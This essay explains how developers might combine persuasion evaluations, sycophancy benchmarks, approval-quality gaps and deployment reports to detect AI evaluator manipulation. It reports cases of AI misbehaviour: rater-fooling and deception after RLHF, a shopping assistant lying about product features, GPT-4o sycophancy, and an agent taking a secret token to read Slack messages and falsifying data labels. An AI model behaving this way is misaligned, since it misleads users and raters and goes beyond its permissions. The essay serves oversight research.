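# Requiring agreement across several manipulation indicators before raising an alarm

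## Four indicators of manipulation and the rules for combining them

Evaluator manipulation means that an AI system wins approval by distorting the judgement of the people who rate it instead of by doing better work. The concern arises because developers train most chatbots to increase the ratings people give them, and a rating records what somebody thought of an output, which can differ from how good the output was. If that difference grows from one generation of models to the next, the developer would like to know early. Nobody can observe the distortion directly, so developers and researchers rely on indirect measurements, which often disagree. The developer then has to decide how many of them must agree before raising an alarm, because requiring too few produces false alarms and requiring too many misses real trends.

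### How training on ratings can reward manipulation

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) is an early account of it. The system begins by acting at random, and from time to time a person compares two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system practises behaving in ways the reward model predicts the person would prefer. Meanwhile, the person judges more pairs where the reward model is least certain. The method needs little human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. With chatbots, people compare written answers instead of clips, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

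This loop includes only the person's verdict, not the goal itself, which caused a problem in the same OpenAI project. The researchers wanted a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the raters into thinking it was grasping the object. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

The robot need not have had a plan, because a gripper that hovers in the right spot gets the same rating as one that holds the object, and training strengthens whatever behavior gets that rating. Cases like this count as evaluator manipulation because the approval came from a distorted judgement, whatever went on inside the system.

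Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities. True quality is what careful experts with unlimited time would find. Human approval is what ordinary raters with limited time report. The training reward is a reward model's automatic prediction of human approval, which the system is trained to maximise. Because the reward model learned from people, it tends to inherit their weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident answers, so a system that exploits the reward model may also exploit people. In that case, human approval rises while true quality does not change.

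### What the indicators measure

The four indicators are persuasion evaluations, sycophancy benchmarks, the approval-quality gap and deployment reports. Each is a repeated measurement whose change across model generations may show growing manipulation of evaluators. An indicator fires when it crosses a threshold that the developer set in advance. Setting the threshold in advance matters because someone who looks through four sets of results afterwards will often find one that moved.

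A persuasion evaluation measures how much a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that Google DeepMind ran on its Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms in the UK, the US and India. Each participant first gave a view, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two fictitious food supplements. About a third of the participants then read static cards that leaned towards one side. The rest talked for at least five turns with the model, which had covert instructions to push one side. In half of these conversations the instructions also required specific manipulative tactics; in the other half they gave only the goal and forbade deception. Afterwards the participants stated their view again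 and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

Akbulut and colleagues take two kinds of result from this. Efficacy is how well the influence works. They report it as an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of participants who changed their view (or acted) after talking with the model, and p₀ is the share who did so after reading the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means the model had no more effect than the cards. If 40% changed after talking with the model and 25% after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be 2. Propensity is how often the model tries manipulative tactics, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight listed cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A second language model counts these replies. The two measures need to be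 tracked separately because the researchers found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides a working example of a threshold. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches them. Gemini 3 Pro had higher manipulative efficacy than the non-AI baseline, but showed no significant increase over earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold. So this indicator did not fire, whether firing means a significant rise since the last generation or crossing a fixed level. The choice of definition can matter because a slow climb may eventually cross a fixed level without a significant rise between any two neighbouring generations.

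Developers can gather this evidence before release, but doing so requires many human participants, and they do not do it for every update. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model when it is first deployed externally, and reassesses later versions only if they add meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An update that changed a model's manner without making it more capable could go untested. Practice also varies between companies. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, while OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its pre-deployment risk framework in April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

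Persuasion evaluations have a more basic weakness as indicators of evaluator manipulation: they usually test the wrong people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse, so the typical participant is a member of the public whom somebody might use the model to influence. Training relies instead on the judgement of raters. The two groups overlap, and Wen and colleagues hired their question-answering raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. But these raters practised on warm-up examples, had only to decide which of two answers was correct, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. A model could get better at changing the public's opinions without getting better at misleading raters like these, or learn to slip faulty code past raters without becoming more persuasive about taxes. Persuasion evaluations also give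 the model covert instructions, whereas evaluator manipulation would arise from training without anyone asking for it.

The most common sycophancy benchmarks need no human participants. They test how often a model sides with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits one of them, SycEval, which follows a script. The tester asks the model a question and marks the answer right or wrong. The tester then makes one of four objections, listed here from weakest to strongest: a bare "I think you are wrong", a claim of expertise, an invented justification, or an invented citation. (In a variant, the objection comes before the model has answered.) Finally, the tester checks whether the answer changed. A change from wrong to right is a progressive flip, and the harmful change, from right to wrong, is a regressive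 flip. The cave rate is the share of answers in which the model gives up a correct position. The follow rate is the share that end up matching whatever the user asserted, right or wrong.

The natural definition of firing is a rise in the cave rate of more than a set margin over the previous model, using the same questions and script. Gupta and colleagues show that small changes in the script's wording can change the score a lot, so the script has to stay fixed. They also draw 20 replies to each question instead of taking only the model's most likely reply. A model that caves on one draw in five will usually stand firm in its most likely reply, so a tester who looked only at that reply would record a cave rate of zero.

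Other benchmarks vary the kind of pressure. SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of objection a model withstands, and BrokenMath tests whether it accepts a false premise in a mathematical proof. But many conversations, such as those about a quarrel or a bereavement, have no correct answer to abandon. For these, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people across three studies to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The resulting scale has eight items grouped into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Language models given the same items could also distinguish chatbots the researchers had made sycophantic from those they had not, so a developer can run the scale without people. Readers tended to think well of a chatbot that showed excitement, so raters whose scores are used in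 training may reward part of what the scale counts as sycophancy.

A scripted benchmark is the quickest of the indicators. A developer can run it on any saved version of a model, including versions from the middle of training, and only has to wait for the replies and the grading.

The approval-quality gap comes closest to the definition of evaluator manipulation, because it puts the raters' opinion beside an independent check of the same outputs. In its simplest form:

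gap = share of outputs that raters approve − share of outputs that are correct

The indicator fires when the new model's gap exceeds the old model's by more than a set margin. Higher approval alone is not enough to indicate manipulation, because better work should also raise approval.

Wen and colleagues made this comparison for a model before and after RLHF, and the same procedure would work for two successive generations. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 raters had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote short programs, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to test each program and decide whether it worked. After RLHF, approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The researchers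 also measured how often raters accepted a wrong output, known as the false positive rate. They used only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that a difference in quality could not explain the result. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two versions of the question task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

These figures deserve much less weight than they first appear to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that in the question task the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw a passage cut so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases it lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could only learn to sound right. When they fixed these faults in one of the question settings, and also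 switched to a newer base model and changed the prompting, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the other two settings. Restoring the faults while keeping the newer model stopped most of the learning, but the hacking did not return, which suggests that the original effect depended on a combination of details in the set-up.

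Wen and colleagues replied, in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, that truncation is common in training software and that real raters with little time cannot read long sources either. This is true of some training, but a developer with ample computing power would avoid both conditions. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is best used as a model for measuring the gap, and its results are weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a well-run training process.

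In other settings, the quality of an answer becomes clear only after the user has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on ratings given at the end of each conversation and scored the purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the purchase score fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did. Liang and colleagues propose that an immediate rating depends on the rater's forecast of how things will turn out, which the assistant's own words have just influenced. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training, so the experiment shows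 how satisfaction and purchase scores can diverge, but provides much less evidence about how easily this would happen with people.

Comparing model generations is also difficult because raters change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. Voters judged the same unchanged pairs of models more harshly over time, with the trend rising in most months. If a developer compares this year's approval for the new model with last year's approval for the old one, harsher rating lowers the new figure and makes the gap look smaller than it is, so the indicator may fail to trigger when it should. The obvious precaution is to have the same raters judge both models in the same period, without knowing which is which. Wen and colleagues did not tell their raters which model was which.

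A developer can measure the gap before release wherever an independent check exists, as with programs that come with tests. Measuring it takes longer than running a scripted benchmark because people have to do the rating; the study by Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of raters' time. Where quality depends on later consequences, the developer must simulate them or wait for them.

Deployment reports are evidence from real use, such as complaints, incident records and studies of conversations. They cover the released model under conditions that testers would not think to create, but they cannot exist before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Before releasing it, the company ran automated evaluations, expert spot checks, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users, but it had no deployment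 evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The update reached everyone on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, after two days of watching user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. An obvious fault like this one can show up within days, but careful studies of conversations take longer. A subtle fault may produce few complaints, because users who have been successfully misled don't know they have anything to complain about.

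To apply the deployment-reports indicator consistently, a developer would compare rates between model generations, such as complaints per million conversations or the share of sampled conversations in which reviewers find manipulation, because raw counts would also rise with the number of users and with press coverage. Deployment reports have one advantage over persuasion evaluations. When a company trains on user feedback, its users are its raters, so the reports come from the people whose judgement is at stake. The update that OpenAI withdrew, for example, had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal.

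### The rules and their error rates

Suppose a developer monitors n indicators. Under the agreement rule, the developer raises the alarm only if all n fire. Under the single-signal rule, one is enough if it fires strongly. Under a k-of-n rule, the developer raises the alarm if at least k fire. This is the same as the agreement rule when k equals n, and the same as the single-signal rule when k is 1 and any firing counts as strong.

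Two numbers describe how well an indicator works. Its false alarm rate is the chance that it fires when there is no real trend, and its detection rate is the chance that it fires when there is one. A rule for combining indicators has a false alarm rate and a detection rate in the same sense. If each indicator fires with probability p, and the indicators are independent of one another, then

P(at least k of n fire) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

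where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j indicators out of n. Putting the indicators' false alarm rate in place of p gives the false alarm rate of the rule, and putting in their detection rate gives the detection rate of the rule.

In this illustration, four independent indicators each have a false alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 70%. These rates are not estimates for any real test.

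| Alarm if | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| any one fires | 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% | 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99% |
| at least two fire | 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5.2% | 1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 92% |
| at least three fire | 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.4% | 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ = 65% |
| all four fire | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 0.7⁴ = 24% |

Requiring all four indicators to agree detects a real trend 24% of the time, compared with 70% for any one indicator alone. Looser rules provide almost all of the same protection against false alarms while detecting more real trends. Going from one required indicator to two cuts the false alarm rate from 34% to 5.2% and lowers the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Going from three to four cuts the false alarm rate by less than half a point and lowers the detection rate by 41 points.

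OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. At that pace, with no real trend, a developer who acted on any one indicator would face between one and two false alarms a year. Requiring two indicators would reduce this to about one every four years, and requiring all four would reduce it to one every two thousand years. Few developers can need a rate that low. Whether one or two false alarms a year is tolerable depends on what an alarm sets off, since a week of extra testing costs much less than a cancelled release.

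The first row of the table is somewhat unfair to the single-signal rule, which requires a strong signal and so should use a stricter threshold than the other rules. To lower the rule's overall false alarm rate to 10%, each indicator's rate would have to fall to 2.6%, because 1 − 0.974⁴ is about 0.10. The effect on detection depends on how the measurements scatter. If they follow bell curves of equal width with and without a trend, each indicator's detection rate drops from 70% to about 45%, and the rule still catches about 91% of real trends. Requiring two of four indicators at the ordinary threshold gives about the same detection rate with half the false alarms.

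All of these figures assume that the four indicators have the same pair of error rates, with each having a 70% chance of showing a real trend. The descriptions above make that assumption doubtful. For example, a model that became better at hiding its errors from raters would widen the approval-quality gap, but its score on a scripted test of agreement with the user might not change.

We also assume that the indicators are independent once we know whether there is a trend, meaning that whether one fires doesn't help predict whether the others will. They can still be related overall, since a real trend should make all of them more likely to fire, but when there is no trend, their false alarms must be independent. This would fail if, for instance, the same language model graded the sycophancy benchmark and counted the manipulative cues in the persuasion evaluation. One quirk of the grader could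 then set off both indicators, and the 0.01% in the last row would be too low.

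## The case for waiting until several indicators agree

In the four-indicator example, the agreement rule missed about three in four real trends, and anyone who defends waiting has to accept that. The argument for waiting is that a single indicator often moves for reasons unrelated to the model, so a developer who acts on it alone will usually be responding to a false alarm.

### When the test moves the score

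In SycEval, the scripted sycophancy benchmark, the tester objects either before the model answers (preemptive) or after (in-context). On mathematics questions, SycEval found sycophancy in 61.75% of preemptive cases and 56.52% of in-context cases, and attributed the gap to timing.

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the scripts differ in wording as well as timing. In the preemptive script, the objection comes before the model's answer, so it always has to name an answer of its own. At its two weakest levels, the in-context script only suggests that the model is wrong. The researchers therefore wrote a version in which the objection follows the model's answer and also names an alternative. Comparing this version with the original in-context script isolates the effect of naming an alternative, and comparing it with the preemptive script isolates the effect of timing.

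The comparison covered three small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three answered multiple-choice questions, and the last two also answered SycEval's own free-form questions, which makes five conditions. Naming an answer raised the follow rate in every condition, by between 14.1 and 49.5 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama's free-form answers to the bare objection. For Llama's free-form answers to the two stronger levels of objection, where both scripts already name an answer, the effect shrank to a few points, as one would expect if naming was the cause. With naming held constant, the timing result reversed in the three conditions that didn't involve Qwen3-4B, so that models followed the user less when the objection came first.

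The audit found a second fault in the formatting instruction that benchmarks usually include so that software can grade the model's reply. This instruction has nothing to do with sycophancy, but moving it from the objection into the question raised caving by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. Taken alone, the 7.8-point fall could be chance (p = 0.10). The difference between the two models is much less likely to be chance (p = 0.0059), although it is not significant under the strictest correction the researchers tried for running many tests. The instruction's wording also changed slightly when it moved. In the free-form questions, where the wording stayed the same, moving the instruction lowered caving by 5.1 points in Llama and did not change it in Qwen3-4B.

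Keeping the script fixed does not solve this problem for a developer comparing model generations. If an old model and a new one respond differently to where an instruction is placed, the new model can score worse on the same script without being any more willing to give in to users. In the audit, moving the instruction widened the gap between the two Qwen models by 26.8 points, enough to cross most thresholds a developer might set.

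A sycophancy score can rise because a model has improved. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, points out that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate includes every change between right and wrong, so a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge raises the rate just as one that abandons a correct answer does. Benchmarks for other behaviors have problems too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. In one of them, a rule that labels everything unsafe beat five of the systems tested. The same model versions also ranked differently depending on the benchmark.

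One objection to waiting is that a developer can repair a suspect benchmark and run it again. Gupta and colleagues say that both faults can be corrected and give three checks: whether one condition names an answer when another does not, where each instruction sits, and whether the report separates harmful changes of answer from helpful ones. A developer who sees a rise can reword the script several ways and find out within days whether the rise persists, without waiting for user complaints or a new persuasion study. The audit also found that the models gave in to objections of every strength, so it doesn't show that sycophancy is an illusion. It covered one benchmark and no frontier models, so the size of these effects in a leading company's models is unknown.

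This reply seems right for known faults but helps less with unknown ones. SycEval appeared in 2025 and the audit in September 2026. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a training study from November, still used the SycEval protocol. Until an audit finds a benchmark's fault, developers cannot repair it. A second indicator that works differently offers some protection in the meantime, because it is unlikely to have the same fault.

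### Agreement between different methods

Psychologists developed this idea long before language models existed. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score mixes the trait the tester wants to measure with the effects of the method. A tester who uses only one method can't separate the two. They compared relying on one method to looking at a distorted room through one eye, where many differently shaped rooms would produce the same image and a second viewpoint would rule out most of them.

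Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate (convergent validation), and more strongly than measures of different traits do (discriminant validation). They found that published tests rarely met these conditions. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected whom the classmates liked, or some other feature of rating, much more than courtesy.

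AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted version of the method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the use of a language model as grader predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models, but testing the same concept did not. This supports requiring a second indicator, but only if it uses a different method from the first.

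Campbell and Fiske provide less support for requiring all the indicators to agree. They call convergence between two clearly distinct methods "a satisfactory minimal requirement", and they ask for some convergence, not complete agreement. They were also writing about validating instruments, not about deciding whether to raise an alarm. A developer could validate its indicators in advance by checking across many past models whether an approval-quality gap and scores on a sycophancy benchmark tend to rise together. If they do, each becomes more credible on its own, and the developer has less reason to wait for both before raising an alarm.

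They also list what a researcher should consider when two methods disagree. Both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the supposed trait may not be a single thing. Only some of these possibilities justify dismissing an indicator that has fired.

### False alarms and credibility

Even sound indicators sometimes fire by chance, so a developer that watches more of them will get more false alarms. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calculates how the risk grows with the number of endpoints, the outcomes by which a trial judges a drug. The usual statistical test gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one endpoint. If a trial has ten independent endpoints and success on any of them counts, that chance rises to about 22%. A developer's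 thresholds are probably looser than 2.5%, and the developer checks its indicators again at every release.

The credibility of alarms depends on what share of them turn out to be false. Suppose one release in ten involves a real trend, and each of the four indicators has the 10% false alarm rate and 70% detection rate of the earlier example. If any one indicator is enough to raise an alarm, about 76% of alarms will be false. That share falls to 34% if the developer requires two indicators, 5% with three, and 0.4% with four.

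About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes kill more people in areas with a worse record of false alarms, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This effect was about as large as the effect of warning times, which suggests that forecasters could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that also meant more false alarms.

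Hospitals have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites a figure of about 820 alarms a day per adult intensive-care patient, more than 80% of which need no action. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (2025), one nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because somebody had silenced the alarm. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015) and found that they responded more slowly when a patient's monitor had produced more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

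But the evidence is mixed. Bonafide's later video study did not find this effect, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses responded in 5.5 minutes when the patient had already had alarms that needed intervention, in 10.7 minutes otherwise, and in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. The residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Surveys rely on what people say they do, so the casualty figures probably deserve more weight, but the two studies leave doubt about how much false alarms erode trust.

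It is also unclear how well this evidence carries over to AI developers. In the earlier example, even the loosest rule produced only one or two false alarms a year, far fewer than 820 a day. But the managers who decide on a release would see how each alarm turned out, whereas the residents in the tornado surveys did not know their county's record. A manager who had delayed three releases because of false alarms might well resist a fourth delay. Openness could help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism about both the warning and its source.

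Drug trials offer a precedent for requiring agreement. For some diseases, the FDA expects a drug to succeed on both of two endpoints, which it calls co-primary endpoints. One approach to testing a migraine drug, for example, requires that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Because the drug must succeed on both endpoints, the second does not add chances of a false success.

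The same precedent shows that requiring agreement makes real effects easier to miss. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent endpoints, it has a 64% chance of detecting both. *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints* (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues, 2007) calculates that the chance falls to 41% with four. The loss is smaller when the endpoints are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance of detecting all four is 66%. The report, written by a drug industry team, recommends using fewer co-primary endpoints where possible, and the FDA advises careful thought before using more than two. Taken as a model for manipulation alarms, trial practice supports requiring two indicators to agree rather than all four.

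There are two more reasons not to rely heavily on the comparison. The FDA asks for both migraine endpoints because relief from both symptoms matters to patients, not because it distrusts either measurement. Disagreement also has opposite consequences in the two cases. A drug that succeeds on only one of its co-primary endpoints normally stays off the market, whereas a model that sets off only one indicator is released under the agreement rule.

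The FDA guidance also describes an alternative to requiring agreement. When success on any one endpoint would be enough, as with a burn treatment that might either speed healing or reduce scarring, the trial can keep that rule and make each test stricter. A developer could likewise let any single indicator raise an alarm but set a stricter threshold for each, which in the earlier example reduced detection much less than the agreement rule did. Chance alarms are therefore a reason to control the overall error rate, and requiring agreement is only one way to do that.

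### What a silent indicator proves

The best argument for waiting is that an indicator that fails to fire is also evidence. Its weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the trend is real than if it is not. With the rates used above, these ratios are:

firing: 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7

silence: (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/3

A developer who starts with a 10% probability of a real trend has odds of 1 to 9. Each indicator that fires multiplies the odds by 7, and each silent one divides them by 3. If the developer runs only one indicator and it fires, the odds become 7 to 9, a probability of 44%. If the developer runs all four, the result depends on how many fire:

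| Indicators firing | Odds of a real trend | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none of four | 1/9 × 1/81 | 0.1% |
| one of four | 1/9 × 7 × 1/27 | 2.8% |
| two of four | 1/9 × 49 × 1/9 | 38% |
| three of four | 1/9 × 343 × 1/3 | 93% |
| all four | 1/9 × 2,401 | 99.6% |

When one indicator fires and three stay silent, the developer has less reason to worry than before the tests, because the probability has fallen from 10% to 2.8%. Anyone who reacts to the one signal and overlooks the other three treats a 2.8% probability as if it were 44%. A stronger signal would raise the probability more, but to reach even odds against three silent indicators, it would have to be 243 times as probable with a real trend as without one. The table also shows that the fourth indicator adds little, since three firing already give 93%. These figures again assume that the indicators are independent.

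The 1/3 is the weak point of this calculation because it assumes that each indicator that didn't fire had a 70% chance of catching the trend, which may be far from true for a particular kind of manipulation. For example, a model that has learned to slip faulty code past raters should widen the approval-quality gap but won't necessarily move the other indicators. If an indicator is equally likely to fire whether or not this trend is real, its likelihood ratio is 1, and its not firing doesn't change the probability. With three such indicators, the probability stays at 44%. If each had a 20% chance of catching the trend, the fact that none fired would lower the probability only to 35%.

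Some indicators give no warning only because nobody has run them, as with deployment reports before a release. If the developer has run only two indicators and one fires, the probability is 21%, far above the 2.8% in the table. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update, so the lack of a warning from such an evaluation was not evidence against sycophancy.

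A test can also be too small. The FDA guidance cautions that a study may fail to find a real effect because it had too few participants. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test before calling a result null, to check whether the data could rule out an effect larger than a set margin. When they moved the format instruction in the free-form questions, Qwen3-4B's follow rate changed by 0.7 points over 196 questions, and the test confirmed that any real effect was smaller than 4.5 points. The same model's follow rate fell 7.8 points on 36 multiple-choice questions, but that sample was too small to establish an effect or rule one out.

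A developer who wants to treat negative results as reassuring could apply the same standard, and record a result as negative only when it rules out a rise large enough to matter. This addresses small samples but not indicators that measure the wrong thing. For those, the developer needs to know how often the indicator detects the kind of manipulation in question. One way to estimate this is to deliberately train a model to manipulate raters and see which indicators fire, much as Rehani and colleagues tested their scale on chatbots they had made sycophantic. If an indicator does not fire on such a model, its negative results should not count against another indicator that has fired.

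## The case for acting on one strong signal

Supporters of the single-signal rule suspect that when only one indicator shows a trend, the others often could not have detected it. They argue that a missed trend may do far more harm than a needless investigation, and that each indicator can detect some failures that the others cannot. If both claims are true, a strong result on one indicator should be enough to raise the alarm.

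### Costs and blind spots

The case of GPT-4o gives some idea of the harm a missed trend can do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, the company faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. A victim-support group had also collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

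These figures show associations, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cautions that such associations do not establish that the chatbot caused each incident. The April 2025 update was online for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the cases. But if sycophancy caused even a small share of them, a week of extra testing would have been a small burden compared with the harm.

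The comparison is less one-sided when the alarm leads to a cancelled release or a withdrawn model. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o also improved its mathematics, science and coding, and one user told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide. The first premise therefore supports investigating after one signal much more strongly than it supports cancelling a release.

There is good evidence for the second premise. In 2026 Anthropic studied how people ask its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, two exceptions to the general pattern. A benchmark of mathematics questions could not have detected this because it contains no such conversations. OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring in March 2025, when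 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so routine monitoring could not have produced the early report from deployment that these emails provided.

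The other indicators may miss a real trend because they have blind spots. But a strong signal is still needed to show that the indicator that fired is right.

### What makes a signal strong

Five features could strengthen a signal: effect size, replication, controls for artefacts, severity, and a mechanism visible in the transcripts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released that September, has useful examples of most of them, although it mainly concerns AI agents that break rules rather than chatbots that flatter.

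The size of a signal should be judged against what chance could produce. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while a monitoring program graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. Both rates are below one in 700, but with so many tasks, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Astra had received 73 flags and Sol 34, the result would have been a clear warning.

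Replication means finding the effect again with new prompts or raters, preferably by a different team. It does not remove artefacts, which are faults in a test that shift the score, because repeating a faulty test produces the same error. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

Controls test for artefacts by changing one thing and checking whether the effect persists. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In 20,000 further runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified labels in none of them, whereas the original rate would have produced about 34 cases. Careless slips would probably not have disappeared completely, so the control strengthens the evidence that the original 17 cases were not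 mistakes.

The more severe the behaviour, the smaller the effect needed to justify an alarm. On OpenAI's scale, level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. A single true case at level 4 would be alarming. But outside artificial tests, every level 4 flag so far has been a false positive, so somebody has to read the transcript before treating even the most severe flag as a strong signal.

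Transcripts can also show how the model got its result. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The equivalent for evaluator manipulation would be a transcript in which the model tells a rater it ran tests that it never ran.

These features suggest calling a signal strong if the change exceeds a margin set in advance, reappears in a fresh sample and persists after controlling for likely artefacts, and if transcripts show how the model misled people. The margin should be smaller for more severe behaviour. Three hypothetical results test this definition.

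In the first, a new model's cave rate rises by 15 percentage points on 500 questions and again on 500 new ones, but the rise almost disappears when the tester rewords the objection. This signal is large and replicated but not strong, because it depends on how the objection is worded.

In the second case, the developer has set a margin of five points for the approval-quality gap. The gap widens by six points with one group of raters and by four with another, and both samples are large enough to rule out zero change. Transcripts show the model inventing test results. No other indicator fires. The repeat fell short of the margin, but results selected for crossing a threshold tend to shrink on repetition, since luck helped some of them cross it. It makes more sense to require only that the repeat rule out zero change, and by that standard this signal is strong.

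In the third example, reviewers read 5,000 conversations with each model. They find six in which the new model uses flattery to dissuade a user from seeking medical help, and one in which the old model does. The behaviour is severe and the transcripts are clear. But if both models were equally likely to do this, the new one would account for at least six of the seven cases about 6% of the time. The reviewers would need to read more conversations to establish a strong signal, but a developer would be reckless to ignore this one. A sensible policy therefore needs a low bar for investigating and a high bar for raising the alarm.

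### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

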